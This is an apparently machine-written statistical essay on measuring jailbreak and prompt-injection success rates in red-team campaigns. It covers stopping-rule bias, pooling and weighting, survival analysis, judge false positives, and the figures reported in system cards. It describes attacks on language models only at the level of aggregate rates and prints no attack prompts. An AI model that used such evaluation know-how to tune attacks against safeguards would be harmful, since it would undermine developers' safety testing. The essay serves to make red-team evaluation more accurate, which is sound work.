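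Averaging sessions exaggerates the jailbreak rate proportionally more for resistant variants. It raises variant A's rate from 40% to 61%, about 1.5 times the true rate, and D's from 2% to 8%, four times the true rate. A is 20 times as vulnerable as D, but averaging sessions makes it appear less than eight times as vulnerable.

### Extra attempts on variants that resist

A more orderly team might plan $n_1$ attempts on every variant and add $n_2$ more on any variant that has not yet failed. Suppose the analyst then divides each variant's successes by its attempts. If the first round produced any successes, the observed rate is $x_1/n_1$. A first round without successes would have added nothing to the average of $x_1/n_1$, so these cases together contribute exactly $p$ to the expected rate. The extended cases come on top of that. They occur with probability $(1-p)^{n_1}$ and have an expected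 rate of $n_2p/(n_1+n_2)$, so

$E(x/n) = p + p(1-p)^{n_1}\,\dfrac{n_2}{n_1+n_2}$

With a true rate of 2%, 20 planned attempts and 180 extra ones, the second term is 0.02 × 0.668 × 0.9, or 1.2 points, so the expected estimate is 3.2%. If many variants had this true rate, a third of them would be jailbroken in the first round and show an average rate of 6.0%. The other two thirds would average 1.8% after the extra attempts. The overall average is too high because only variants with no successes in the first round get extra attempts, so the high first-round estimates are never corrected.

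This rule almost doubles the estimated rate for very resistant variants but hardly affects it for variants that nearly always fail in the first round. The bias peaks at 1.6 percentage points when $p$ is $1/(n_1+1)$, which is just under 5% here. If testers had used the rule on A to D, the expected equal-variant rate would be 17.5% instead of 16.75%, and almost all of the difference would come from C and D.

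### Pooling within a variant, then averaging across variants

Testers decide whether to make attempt $t$ before they know how it will turn out. Their decision can depend on everything that happened earlier, but attempt $t$, if they make it, still succeeds with probability $p$. Adding up over all possible attempts gives

$E(\text{successes}) = \displaystyle\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} P(\text{attempt } t \text{ takes place})\times p = p\,E(\text{attempts})$

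This result is known as Wald's identity. Shin and colleagues extend it to experiments in which earlier results also influence which of several options to try next. It holds as long as the expected number of attempts is finite.

If testers run many sessions on one variant, total successes divided by total attempts will therefore approach $p$, even though each session's rate is biased. For example, with a true rate of 2%, the two-stage rule leads to an average of 140.2 attempts and 2.80 successes per session, and 2.80/140.2 is 2%.

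The identity does not justify pooling across variants, which would still give roughly the harmonic mean of their rates if testers ran equally many such sessions on each. The analyst therefore needs two steps:

1. Within each variant, divide all successes by all attempts.
2. Average the variants' rates, using whichever weights match the chosen estimand.

The counts for A to D could have come from 20 sessions on each variant, with each ending at its first success. The table shows what three methods would give if the true rates were 40%, 20%, 5% and 2%. The first row contains expected values.

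| Method | A | B | C | D | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the sessions' own rates | 61.1% | 40.2% | 15.8% | 8.0% | 31.3% |
| Pool within variants, then average | 40% | 20% | 5% | 2% | 16.75% |
| Pool everything | | | | | 5.2% |

The first two rows both use inverse-cluster-size weights. They differ only in whether the analyst defined the clusters as sessions or variants, and that choice nearly doubles the overall rate.

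The first step requires a log of every attempt, including those in sessions that ended without a success. Suppose testers on a variant with a 2% rate stop at the first success or give up after 25 failures. Pooling all of their attempts gives 2% in the long run. If the log contains only the successful sessions, the pooled rate is 8.4%, because those sessions average about 12 attempts for each success.

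Pooling also needs a reasonable number of successes. If testers stop a variant at its $r$th success, $r/N$ is still too high by roughly $p(1-p)/r$, where $N$ is the total number of attempts. For C, with twenty successes, the excess is about a quarter of a percentage point.

### When testers or goals differ

Wald's identity gives the right answer within a variant only if the pooled attempts share one success rate. Suppose two testers attack the same variant, one succeeding on 20% of attempts and the other on 2%, and both stop each session at the first success. On average, the first needs 5 attempts per success and the second needs 50. If they run equally many sessions, pooling gives 2/55, or 3.6%, although the average of their rates is 11%. The pooled rate is lower because the less skilled tester makes ten times as many attempts.

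Differences in goal difficulty cause the same problem. In the earlier example, attempts on B succeeded 30% of the time on easy goals and 5% on hard ones. If testers ran equally many sessions on each type and stopped each session at its first success, pooling B's attempts would give a success rate of 8.6%, compared with 17.5% for an even mix of goals.

The remedy is to pool only attempts that plausibly have the same chance of success, such as those by one tester on one variant and one type of goal, and to average afterwards. But this soon leaves very little data in each group. A tester may have run only one session on a variant, and a single session that stopped at its first success contains surprisingly little usable information about $p$. Let $f(t)$ be the estimate an analyst would report after a session of $t$ attempts. For it to be unbiased, the sum of $f(t)\,p(1-p)^{t-1}$ over all $t$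 must equal $p$. Dividing by $p$ gives

$f(1) + f(2)(1-p) + f(3)(1-p)^2 + \dots = 1$

for every possible $p$. That is true only if $f(1) = 1$ and all the other values are zero. So the only unbiased estimate from one session's length is 100% if the first attempt succeeded and 0% if it did not.

This would be an absurd estimate for one tester, but its average over many testers works well. That average is the share of testers whose first attempt succeeded, and it is an unbiased estimate of their average success rate, whatever they did afterwards. With 100 testers, half of each kind in the example, its expected value would be 11% and its standard error about 3 points.

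Tarafdar, Sultana and Sinha (2020), in *Unbiased Sequential Binomial/Trinomial Parameter(s) Estimation*, show that when testing stops at a fixed number of successes, attempts divided by successes is an unbiased estimate of $1/p$, the average number of attempts per success. For the two testers, the estimate is 27.5, and the misleading 3.6% is its reciprocal. If nobody gave up early, an analyst with one session per tester might do better to report the average number of attempts needed for a break, which uses every attempt in the log.

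### Exact corrections for known stopping rules

For testing that stops at the $r$th success, Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, gave an unbiased estimate that needs only a small change to the usual one:

$\hat p = \dfrac{r-1}{N-1}$

The last attempt is always a success under this rule, so the correction leaves it out and estimates the rate as $(r-1)/(N-1)$. This estimate is unbiased when $r$ is at least 2. Given $N$, every arrangement of the $r-1$ earlier successes among the first $N-1$ attempts is equally likely, so the chance that the first attempt succeeded is $(r-1)/(N-1)$. Averaging this chance over all possible values of $N$ gives the overall probability that the first attempt succeeds, which is $p$.

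If the testers stopped at the twentieth success on each of A to D, the corrected rates are 19/49, 19/99, 19/399 and 19/999, or 38.8%, 19.2%, 4.8% and 1.9%. Their average is 16.2%, about half a percentage point below the uncorrected 16.75%, so the choice of weights matters much more than the correction when each variant has twenty successes. The correction matters a great deal if testers stop at the second success. If that success comes on the eleventh attempt, the observed rate is 18% and the corrected rate is 10%.

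Girshick, Mosteller and Savage extended the idea to other stopping rules in 1946. In the version that Tarafdar and colleagues review, the analyst counts the sequences of successes and failures that lead to the observed end point without triggering the stopping rule earlier. The unbiased estimate is the share of those sequences that begin with a success. The rule must be certain to end testing eventually.

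Suppose testers stop at their third success or give up at their fifth failure. The table lists every way a session can end.

| Successes | Failures | Possible sequences | Sequences that begin with a success | Observed rate | Unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 16.7% | 20% |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 28.6% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 4 | 15 | 5 | 42.9% | 33.3% |
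| 3 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 60% | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 75% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The correction lowers the rate when a success ended the session and raises it when a failure did, except in the two extreme rows, where every attempt had the same result and the rate does not change. Two successes and five failures give the same estimate as three successes and four failures, because the two outcomes differ only in the final attempt.

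All of these corrections require the analyst to know the stopping rule, which red-teamers seldom write down. If someone stopped "when it felt hopeless," the analyst cannot tell which sequences of results to count.

### Whether to insist on an unbiased estimate

Under the two-stage rule, the same method amounts to using only the first round of attempts. Testers extend testing of a variant only after 20 failures in a row, so no sequence that leads to an extension can begin with a success. The unbiased estimate for every such variant is therefore zero, even if half of the 180 extra attempts succeeded. For a variant that stopped after the first round, the estimate is the usual $x_1/20$.

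*What inference for two-stage phase II trials?* (Porcher and Desseaux, 2012) discusses cancer trials that stop after a first stage if too few patients respond. The red-team rule has the same form, with successes and failures swapped. For these designs, statisticians have proved that the first-stage rate, averaged over all the ways to reach a given end point, has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimate from the same counts.

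Porcher and Desseaux also describe two alternatives. A bias-corrected estimate subtracts the bias that the stopping rule would cause if the corrected rate were true. A conditional estimate is designed to be unbiased only among the extended trials, and for the red-team rule it equals the success rate in the second round. The table applies each method to two hypothetical variants.

| Estimate | One success in 20 attempts, then stopped | No successes in 20, then 4 in 180 |
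|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| Unbiased over all outcomes | 5.0% | 0% |
| Bias-corrected | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Unbiased among extended variants | does not apply | 2.2% |

An estimate of 0% would be useless to a security team that has four working jailbreaks for the second variant. The estimate is also very sensitive to the rule for extending testing. If the testers had been willing to extend after one success as well as after none, the unbiased estimate for a variant with 4 successes in 200 attempts would be 1.6% instead of 0%.

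Even for a single variant, the observed rate can be more accurate than the unbiased estimate. At a true rate of 2%, the unbiased estimate has a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of 3.1 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the observed rate. Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues (2021) describe this as a common dilemma in trials that change course as results come in, because unbiased estimates tend to be less precise (*Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I*).

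The case for the unbiased estimate is stronger when the analyst wants an average over several variants, because random errors partly cancel in an average but a bias that affects every variant in the same direction does not. With ten variants that all have a true rate of 2%, the typical error of the average is 1.0 points using first-round rates and 1.4 using observed rates. The first-round average is already more accurate with three such variants. For A to D, the typical errors are nearly equal, at 3.8 points using first-round rates and 3.7 using observed rates, because most of the error comes from chance results on A and B.

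A sensible compromise is to calculate the overall average from the first-round rates and report each extended variant's observed rate alongside the stopping rule. A likelihood-based model can use both rounds at once, but it requires assumptions about how rates differ across variants.

Medical statisticians have not settled which kind of unbiasedness matters most. Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues (2022), in *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II*, slightly prefer conditional estimates, since the analyst knows whether the trial stopped early. Their example is MUSEC, a trial of cannabis extract for muscle stiffness in multiple sclerosis, which they treat as a simple two-stage design. Relief was 13.7 percentage points more common with the extract than with a placebo. The conditional estimate, designed to be unbiased among trials that continued, was 17.2 points, while the estimate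 designed to be unbiased over all outcomes was 12.8. The estimates differ this much because the trial nearly stopped at the halfway analysis.

Their simulations show why both perspectives are reasonable. When the true effect was 14 points, the ordinary estimate averaged 14.4 over all trials. But it averaged 19.7 in trials that stopped early and 11.3 in those that continued, and someone reading a single trial's report sees a trial of only one of these two kinds.

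Clinical trial researchers seldom correct for any of this. Of 46 trials in leading journals that stopped early under a group sequential design (one with planned interim analyses), only three reported a correction. Robertson and colleagues recommend choosing a method of adjustment before the trial and reporting the adjusted estimate beside the ordinary one, partly to prevent researchers from picking the most favorable estimate. Red-teamers could do the same when they can state their stopping rule in advance.

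### When testers return to the variants that look weak

The bias can also run in the other direction. Suppose testers make 20 attempts on each variant and add 180 only where they have found at least one success, as a team might if it wanted to collect as many working jailbreaks as possible. A variant with a true rate of 2% now has an expected observed rate of 0.8%. The bias is again 1.2 points, but it is now downward because the extra attempts tend to lower high early rates, while variants with no early successes stay at 0%.

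Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved a general version of this result in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*. Their proof covers experiments with a fixed total number of observations, in which a better result for one option makes the experimenter more likely to choose it again. If an option's results also do not affect how the experimenter chooses among the others, every option's observed average is, in expectation, no higher than its true average.

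In their simplest example, an experimenter tries two options once each, then gives a third try to whichever did better, or to the first if they tied. If the first variant's true jailbreak rate is 40% and the second's is 20%, their formulas give expected observed rates of 37.6% and 15.2%. That one choice makes the second variant look, on average, about a quarter less vulnerable than it is.

Shin and colleagues object that this result could mislead practitioners, because it covers only the choice of what to sample next. They distinguish three ways results can bias an estimate. Returning to options that have done well makes their observed rates too low. Stopping because of good results makes the rates too high, as does reporting an option because it did best. A red-team report that gives only the highest observed rate has this last bias. If four variants all had a true rate of 5% and received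 100 attempts each, the highest observed rate would average about 7%.

Campaigns can combine all three, so the direction of the overall bias may be hard to guess. Shin and colleagues prove that for lil'UCB, an algorithm that looks for the best of several options, the reported option's average is too high in expectation, even though the algorithm keeps returning to options that look good. In *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (2019), the same researchers add a fourth source, "rewinding", or going back to the data as they stood at an earlier time. A red team would do this by reporting its success rate as of the week the rate peaked.

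For any one variant, their formula for the bias is

expected observed rate − true rate = −Cov(observed rate, attempts) / mean number of attempts

The bias in the observed rate depends on the covariance between that rate and the number of attempts. This follows from Wald's identity, just as the gap between the pooled and equal-variant rates followed from simple algebra. Here the covariance is over imagined repeats of the whole campaign on one variant, whereas the earlier one was over the variants in a single campaign. If repeats with higher success rates tend to be shorter, the covariance is negative and the observed rate is too high on average. An analyst can't calculate the covariance from a single run, but can simulate it if they know the stopping rule.

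Nie and colleagues tested three corrections. In the first, the experimenter takes two observations at each step, uses one to decide what to do next and keeps the other for the estimate. This removes the bias but leaves half the data out of the estimate. The second is a conditional likelihood method, which adjusts for the probability of each choice the experimenter made. It removed at least 80% of the bias in all of their main simulations and usually reduced the overall error, but it requires a known selection rule and some deliberate randomness in the choices. The third weights each observation by one over its probability of selection. Its average squared errors were 2.4 to 4 times as large as those of the uncorrected averages.

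Neither of the two main corrections works on an existing log, but the first would be easy to adapt for language models whose responses to the same prompt vary. The team could send each prompt twice, show the tester one response and keep the other for estimation. A response that happened to be harmful would then no longer both end the session and raise the estimate. Stopping after an unusually effective prompt would still bias the estimate, because the hidden response to that prompt is also more likely to be harmful.

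### A medical parallel in fertility treatment

A course of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) closely parallels a red-team session. A couple may go through several treatment cycles, each of which can succeed or fail, and a birth usually ends the sequence, at least for a while. *Modeling In Vitro Fertilization Data Considering Multiple Outcomes* (Ghaheri, Rasekhi and colleagues, 2018) analyses 996 cycles in 511 women at an Iranian institute, with one to three cycles each. Women with more cycles had lower odds of success (odds ratio 0.68). The paper treats this as evidence of informative cluster size and weights each cycle by the inverse of the woman's number of cycles. It does not discuss whether some women had fewer cycles because they succeeded.

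If they had, the weights could cause the same problem as averaging red-team sessions. Suppose every woman has a 30% chance of success in each cycle and stops after a success or three cycles. Weighting women equally gives an expected success rate of about 45%, while pooling the cycles gives 30% in the long run. If half the women instead have a 40% chance and half have a 20% chance, equal weighting still gives about 45%, and pooling gives 28.9%. Equal weighting then overstates the average woman's 30% chance by about fifteen points, while pooling understates it by about one. The success rate in first cycles alone has an expected value of exactly 30%.

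The real data do not follow such a strict rule. If women stopped only after a success or a third cycle, every woman with only one cycle would have succeeded, and the link between cycles and success would be much stronger than an odds ratio of 0.68. Some women must have stopped for other reasons, and the study covered only one year of treatment. Part of the association may also come from real differences in fertility, which cluster weighting was designed to handle.

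Ghaheri and colleagues mainly compared treatments and groups of patients, and the weights probably did less harm to those comparisons. In the hypothetical clinic, a group with a 30% chance per cycle has 1.71 times the odds of success of a group with a 20% chance. Weighting women equally inflates both groups' rates by similar amounts, so the odds ratio only rises to 1.75. In the study, the odds ratio for frozen against fresh embryos was 2.50 without weights and 2.26 with them. Women aged 38 to 40 had significantly lower odds of success than women under 35 only in the weighted analysis, but the results were nearly the same, with an odds ratio of 0.68 (p = 0.052) without weights and 0.67 (p = 0.050) with them.

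Whether the inverse weights were right therefore depends on the question. They give the success rate for a randomly chosen cycle from a randomly chosen woman's record. Early successes inflate that rate, so it is not the right estimate of a couple's chances in their next cycle. Using only first cycles would be better for that purpose, but the institute had no records of treatment elsewhere, so a woman's first recorded cycle may not have been her first.

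## Comparing variants at equal effort when testers learn or give up

The corrections for stopping rules assume that all pooled attempts have the same chance of success. This is rarely true of human testers, who improve with practice, reuse what worked elsewhere and abandon targets that seem hopeless. Suppose two variants are equally vulnerable, and testers succeed on 1% of their first 100 attempts against each and 5% of later attempts. If one variant receives 100 attempts and the other 1,000, their expected success rates are 1% and 4.6%. As noted earlier, reweighting cannot make such rates comparable.

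Individual testers may improve while a campaign's overall success rate stays flat, for instance if beginners keep arriving or the easy goals run out. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, successes on each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, but *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* notes that participants could adapt what worked on one model for use on others.

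Analysts can still compare variants fairly by estimating how likely a tester is to succeed on each one within the same number of attempts.

### Success within k attempts

Let $h_j$ be the chance that attempt $j$ succeeds, given that the first $j-1$ attempts failed. Statisticians call this the hazard. A tester with no success after $k$ attempts has failed at every one of them, so

success within $k$ attempts = $1 - (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_k)$

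The hazards can rise as testers learn or fall as they run out of ideas. If all the hazards equal $p$, the formula becomes $1-(1-p)^k$, as in the earlier calculation for 392 responses. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) cautions that this simpler formula may not describe adaptive attacks or requests that differ in difficulty.

Ignoring differences in difficulty between goals can greatly overstate the jailbreak rate. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of success on half of a variant's goals and a 0.2% chance on the other half. Putting the average rate of 10.1% into the formula gives 65.5% within ten attempts. The correct figure is 45.6%, because most of the easy goals fall within ten attempts but very few of the hard ones do. The hazard also drops from 10.1% on the first attempt to 2.2% after ten failures because most of the remaining goals are hard, so a falling hazard doesn't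 prove that testers are getting worse.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in jailbreaking data on 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the chance of having had no success fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. For most models, the average of this chance over prompts fell much more slowly, because a few prompts had tiny success rates. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which failed on every prompt within the sampling budget.

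Two variants with the same success rate per attempt can therefore differ at equal effort. If attempts always succeed on a fifth of goals and never on the rest, the variant's jailbreak rate is 20% however many attempts testers make. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success on every goal, the rate reaches 89% within ten attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder form of this effect when they varied the randomness of two Llama 2 models' responses. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose with randomness.

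### Estimating it from a fixed number of attempts

Suppose testers made $n$ attempts at one goal and $c$ of them succeeded. The standard estimate, which Schaeffer and colleagues credit to Mark Chen and colleagues' 2021 work on code-writing models, is

success within $k$ attempts ≈ $1 - \dfrac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$

The denominator counts the ways to choose $k$ attempts from the log, and the numerator counts the choices that contain only failures. With 10 attempts, 2 successes and $k=3$, 56 of the 120 possible choices contain no success, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53.3%. Putting the observed rate of 20% into $1-(1-p)^3$ instead gives 48.8%. Estimates made this way are too low on average because the formula is concave in $p$.

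The table applies the estimate to the running example, assuming that testers fixed their budgets in advance and pursued a single goal.

| Variant | Within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 99.7% | 100% |
| B | 20% | 90.5% | 100% |
| C | 5% | 40.5% | 93.5% |
| D | 2% | 18.4% | 64.5% |
| Equal-variant average | 16.75% | 62.3% | 89.5% |

A is twice as vulnerable as B on one attempt, but the two are indistinguishable at 50 attempts. The number of attempts, $k$, is therefore part of the estimand and should be based on how many tries a real attacker would have.

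The estimate has three conditions. The first is that $n$ must be at least $k$. A received only 50 attempts, so estimating what would happen within 100 requires extrapolating with a statistical model.

Second, the attempts must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Suppose a tester fails 50 times, works out what to do and succeeds on 10 of the next 50 attempts. The formula gives 67% for success within ten attempts, although the first ten all failed. The 67% is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts drawn at random from the whole log, which includes attempts made after the tester had worked out what to do. Analysts should also apply the formula to each goal separately and then average the results, for the same reason that the 65.5% figure above was wrong.

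The third condition is that results must not determine $n$. If a session stops at its first success, on attempt $T$, the formula gives $k/T$. For example, if the first success comes on the twentieth attempt, the formula gives a 50% chance of success within ten attempts, even though that tester's first ten attempts all failed. With $k=1$, the formula gives $1/T$, the biased session rate from the previous section.

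### Figures by number of attempts in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards. Several of Anthropic's cards give success rates by number of attempts for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

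Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) uses a newer Gray Swan benchmark of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from public competitions. It reports success rates within 1, 10 and 15 attempts. The last column below shows what the rates for 10 and 15 attempts would be if every attempt had the same chance of success as the first.

| Model | One attempt | More attempts | If the chance were constant |
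|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% (10), 63% (100) | 38.2%, 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% (200) | over 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% (10), 6.5% (15) | 5.8%, 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% (10), 4.8% (15) | 3.9%, 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% (10), 1.0% (15) | 0.7%, 1.0% |

The last row uses the unrounded rate, 5 successes in 7,124 runs. Rows from different benchmarks are not comparable, but within each row the gap between the last two columns suggests how unevenly the successes are spread. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had a constant 17.8% chance of success, the cumulative success rate would have exceeded 78.6% by the eighth attempt, so a substantial share of the test must have been far more resistant than the average. Fable 5.1 shows no such gap, but at rates this low the two columns would be close even if the successes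 were unevenly spread. Its 1.0% and 0.1% rates are based on the same five successes.

A fixed set of attacks gives every model the same effort, and no tester learns or quits, but the attacks themselves can reflect unequal effort. Anthropic explains that models targeted in the competitions tend to do worse on the benchmark because participants tailored their attacks to them, so it reports only models that were not targets. Selecting attacks also raises the rates overall, so a success rate within ten attempts is hard to interpret without knowing where the attacks came from. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, attacks taken from the 2025 competition succeeded on nearly 100% of behaviours within ten queries for most models. Ten independent attempts at that competition's pooled rate of 3.46% would produce at least one success only about 30% of the time.

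### Sessions that end without a success

Human campaigns have no fixed number of attempts per session. Some testers stop when they succeed, while others leave after a number of failures that might be three or thirty. To estimate the probability of success within $k$ attempts, an analyst has to decide how to treat sessions that ended unsuccessfully before attempt $k$.

Dropping the sessions in which testers gave up can hide real differences. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), the paper on the dataset from that competition, reports how many submissions teams made before first defeating each defence, counting only teams that eventually did. The averages were 89 for text classifiers and 506 for a language model acting as a judge. If more teams gave up against the judge, the real gap is probably larger. Suppose every tester quits after 50 failures. Successful sessions then take an average of 23 attempts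 on a variant with a 1% chance of success per attempt, and 21 on a variant with a 2% chance. The averages are nearly the same, although one variant is twice as vulnerable, because testers quit before the longer sessions can succeed.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate, a standard tool in medical research, includes each session until it ends. For each attempt number, the analyst estimates the hazard by dividing the number of first successes by the number of sessions still running. The analyst then multiplies together the chances of failure, each of which is one minus the hazard. The table shows this calculation for 100 hypothetical sessions on one variant.

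| Attempt | Sessions still running | First successes | Quit after this failure | Hazard | Success so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 80 | 8 | 22 | 10% | 19% |
| 3 | 50 | 10 | 15 | 20% | 35.2% |
| 4 | 25 | 5 | | 20% | 48.2% |

After the third attempt, for example, the chance of having had no success is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 64.8%. The estimated chance of at least one success within four attempts is 48.2%. Dropping the 47 sessions in which testers quit early would raise this estimate to 62.3%. Pooling all 255 attempts gives a success rate of 12.9% per attempt. Treating that rate as constant gives a 42.6% chance of success within four attempts, which is too low because the hazard rises from 10% to 20%.

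When testers run several sessions each, the cluster weights described earlier can be used again. Anyaso-Samuel and Datta (2022), in *Adjusting for informative cluster size in pseudo-value based regression approaches*, describe survival estimates that weight both the events and the numbers at risk by one over the size of the cluster. In one of their datasets, on how long teeth last, patients who started with more teeth kept them longer. For a red team, each tester would be a cluster of sessions. If one tester's first attempts succeed in 9 of 90 sessions and another's in 5 of 10, the hazard at the first attempt is 14% counting sessions equally and 30% counting testers equally. As before, the weights are safe only if the number of sessions each tester ran did not depend on how earlier sessions turned out.

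### When discouraged testers leave

The Kaplan-Meier estimate assumes that testers who quit would have gone on to succeed as often as those who stayed. Discouraged testers would probably have succeeded less often, since they may be less skilled, have harder goals, or have quit after seeing that they were making no progress. Statisticians call this informative dropout.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate can be much too high when weaker testers give up early. Suppose half of the testers succeed on 20% of attempts and half on 2%, and that the weaker half give up after five failures while the others continue to twenty attempts. If everyone had continued, 66% would have succeeded within twenty attempts. The Kaplan-Meier estimate approaches 97.8% as the number of testers grows, because only strong testers remain after the fifth attempt and the method assumes that those who quit would have succeeded at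 the same rate.

Fertility researchers face the same problem when couples stop treatment. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Cumulative live birth rates for low-prognosis women over 5 years*, followed 17,698 women at a Shanghai hospital and calculated each birth rate in two ways. The optimistic estimate assumes that women who stopped would have had the same chance of having a baby as those who continued, while the conservative estimate assumes that they would never have had one.

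For red-team sessions, the optimistic figure is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, and the conservative figure is the share of all sessions that succeeded within $k$ attempts. In the table of 100 sessions, these are 48.2% and 33%. If quitters would have had half the stayers' chance at each later attempt, the estimate is 41%. In the example with strong and weak testers, the range is 54.2% to 97.8%, which includes the true 66% but is too wide to be much help. A smaller $k$ often gives a more useful comparison. At five attempts, nobody has quit yet, so both figures are 38.4%.

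Chen and colleagues say the true values must lie between the two figures. That is less certain in red-teaming, where the best testers may be the ones who leave, perhaps because another variant offers a better prize. If so, the estimate is too low. The only guaranteed upper limit comes from assuming that every quitter was about to succeed. For the 100 sessions, that limit is 80%.

Assumptions about people who quit can change which group looks better. In the Shanghai study, women under 35 who had produced few eggs despite normal test results had a five-year birth rate of 80.8% on the optimistic assumption, compared with 79.3% for a group with good results. On the conservative assumption, their rate was lower than the comparison group's, at 66.0% against 72.5%. The ranking of two model variants could reverse in the same way if testers gave up on one more often than the other. An analyst can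 conclude that variant A is more vulnerable than variant B without relying on either assumption about dropout only if A's conservative figure exceeds the upper limit for B.

### Survival analyses of attacks on language models

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applied these methods directly to jailbreaks. An automated attacker tried up to ten plans on each of 176 harmful requests, with up to ten conversational turns per plan, and stopped at the first plan that succeeded. The hazard is the chance that a plan succeeds after all earlier ones have failed. Since the attacker always continued to the tenth plan unless one succeeded, the Kaplan-Meier curve at each point is the share of requests already jailbroken, and informative dropout cannot arise.

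They summarise each curve by adding up its values over the ten plans, a measure they call restricted mean jailbreak discovery. If an attacker breaks 60% of requests on each of two models, always with the first plan on one and always with the tenth on the other, the sums are 6.0 and 0.6. The measure therefore separates models that reach the same final rate at different speeds. Across five models from 2025, Qwen3-Next was the easiest to break and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the hardest, and the ranking was the same for different numbers of plans.

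Talokar and colleagues compared attack languages using a Cox model, which gives each harmful goal its own baseline hazard and estimates how much a language multiplies it. Against Qwen3-Next, Telugu attacks were less likely to succeed at each step than English ones (95% interval for the multiplier: 0.44 to 0.74). Against Gemini 3 Flash, Urdu attacks were more likely to succeed than English ones (1.18 to 2.08). There were no clear differences between languages for GPT-5.1.

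A red team could put variants in place of languages:

hazard on variant $i$, goal $g$, attempt $j$ = $h_g(j) \times \exp(\beta_i)$

The baseline $h_g(j)$ can rise or fall in any way as testers learn, and $\exp(\beta_i)$ measures how vulnerable variant $i$ is at the same attempt number. This handles learning more directly than any weighting of $x/n$. However, the model assumes that a variant multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every attempt, which fails if practice helps much more on some variants than on others. It also counts attempts within a session, so a tester with weeks of experience on other models still starts at attempt one. The late attacks on o3 would look like early successes here too, unless the analyst adjusts for prior experience. Like the Kaplan-Meier estimate, the model also assumes that quitting is unrelated to the chance of later success, given the variant and goal.

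An earlier study, *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), applied survival analysis to conversations under adversarial pressure. Half of the high-risk conversations had failed by about the fourth round, while typical low-risk ones lasted until about the eighth, when observation ended. A conversation failed when the model became inconsistent, which need not break any rule, so these figures are not jailbreak rates. The risk groups also depended on how far each conversation drifted as it went on. Such groups may help predict failure, but comparing variants requires groups fixed before testing starts.

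### Scoring errors grow with effort

An automated judge that wrongly flags 0.5% of safe responses looks accurate. If its errors are independent, the chance that it reports at least one success on a perfectly safe model is $1 - 0.995^k$:

| Attempts on a perfectly safe model | Chance of at least one false success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 39.4% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% |

Unequal effort makes this worse. Suppose the same judge never misses a real success, and testers make 1,000 attempts on the safe model and 50 on a vulnerable model with a true jailbreak rate of 2%. The judge has a 99.3% chance of reporting at least one break on the safe model and a 72% chance on the vulnerable one.

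Missed successes distort the estimated chance of at least one success less as attempts accumulate, because a tester who can break a model once can usually do it again. If the true success rate is 2% per attempt, the chance of success within 100 attempts is 86.7%. A judge that misses a tenth of successes but makes no false reports would lower the estimate only to 83.7%. The false positive rate matters most when estimating the chance of success within many attempts.

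That rate can differ between variants. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two judges often mistook one characteristic safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made on other models. They express the expected flagged rate for one attempt as

flagged rate = (true positive rate × $p$) + (false positive rate × (1 − $p$))

An analyst who knows both error rates can solve this for $p$. If a judge catches 90% of successes, wrongly flags 0.5% of failures and flags 0.6% of all attempts, the true rate is about 0.11%. But if the false positive rate is 0.6%, the true rate is zero, so the correction for resistant variants requires a very precise estimate of the judge's small false positive rate.

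Talokar and colleagues had people check their judges. On 260 samples, the judge that decided whether a step had succeeded had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.94, meaning that 99% of the successes it reported were real and it detected 94% of the real ones. But precision depends on how common real successes are. If a model is perfectly safe, every success a judge reports is false, so the judge's precision is zero no matter how rarely it makes mistakes.

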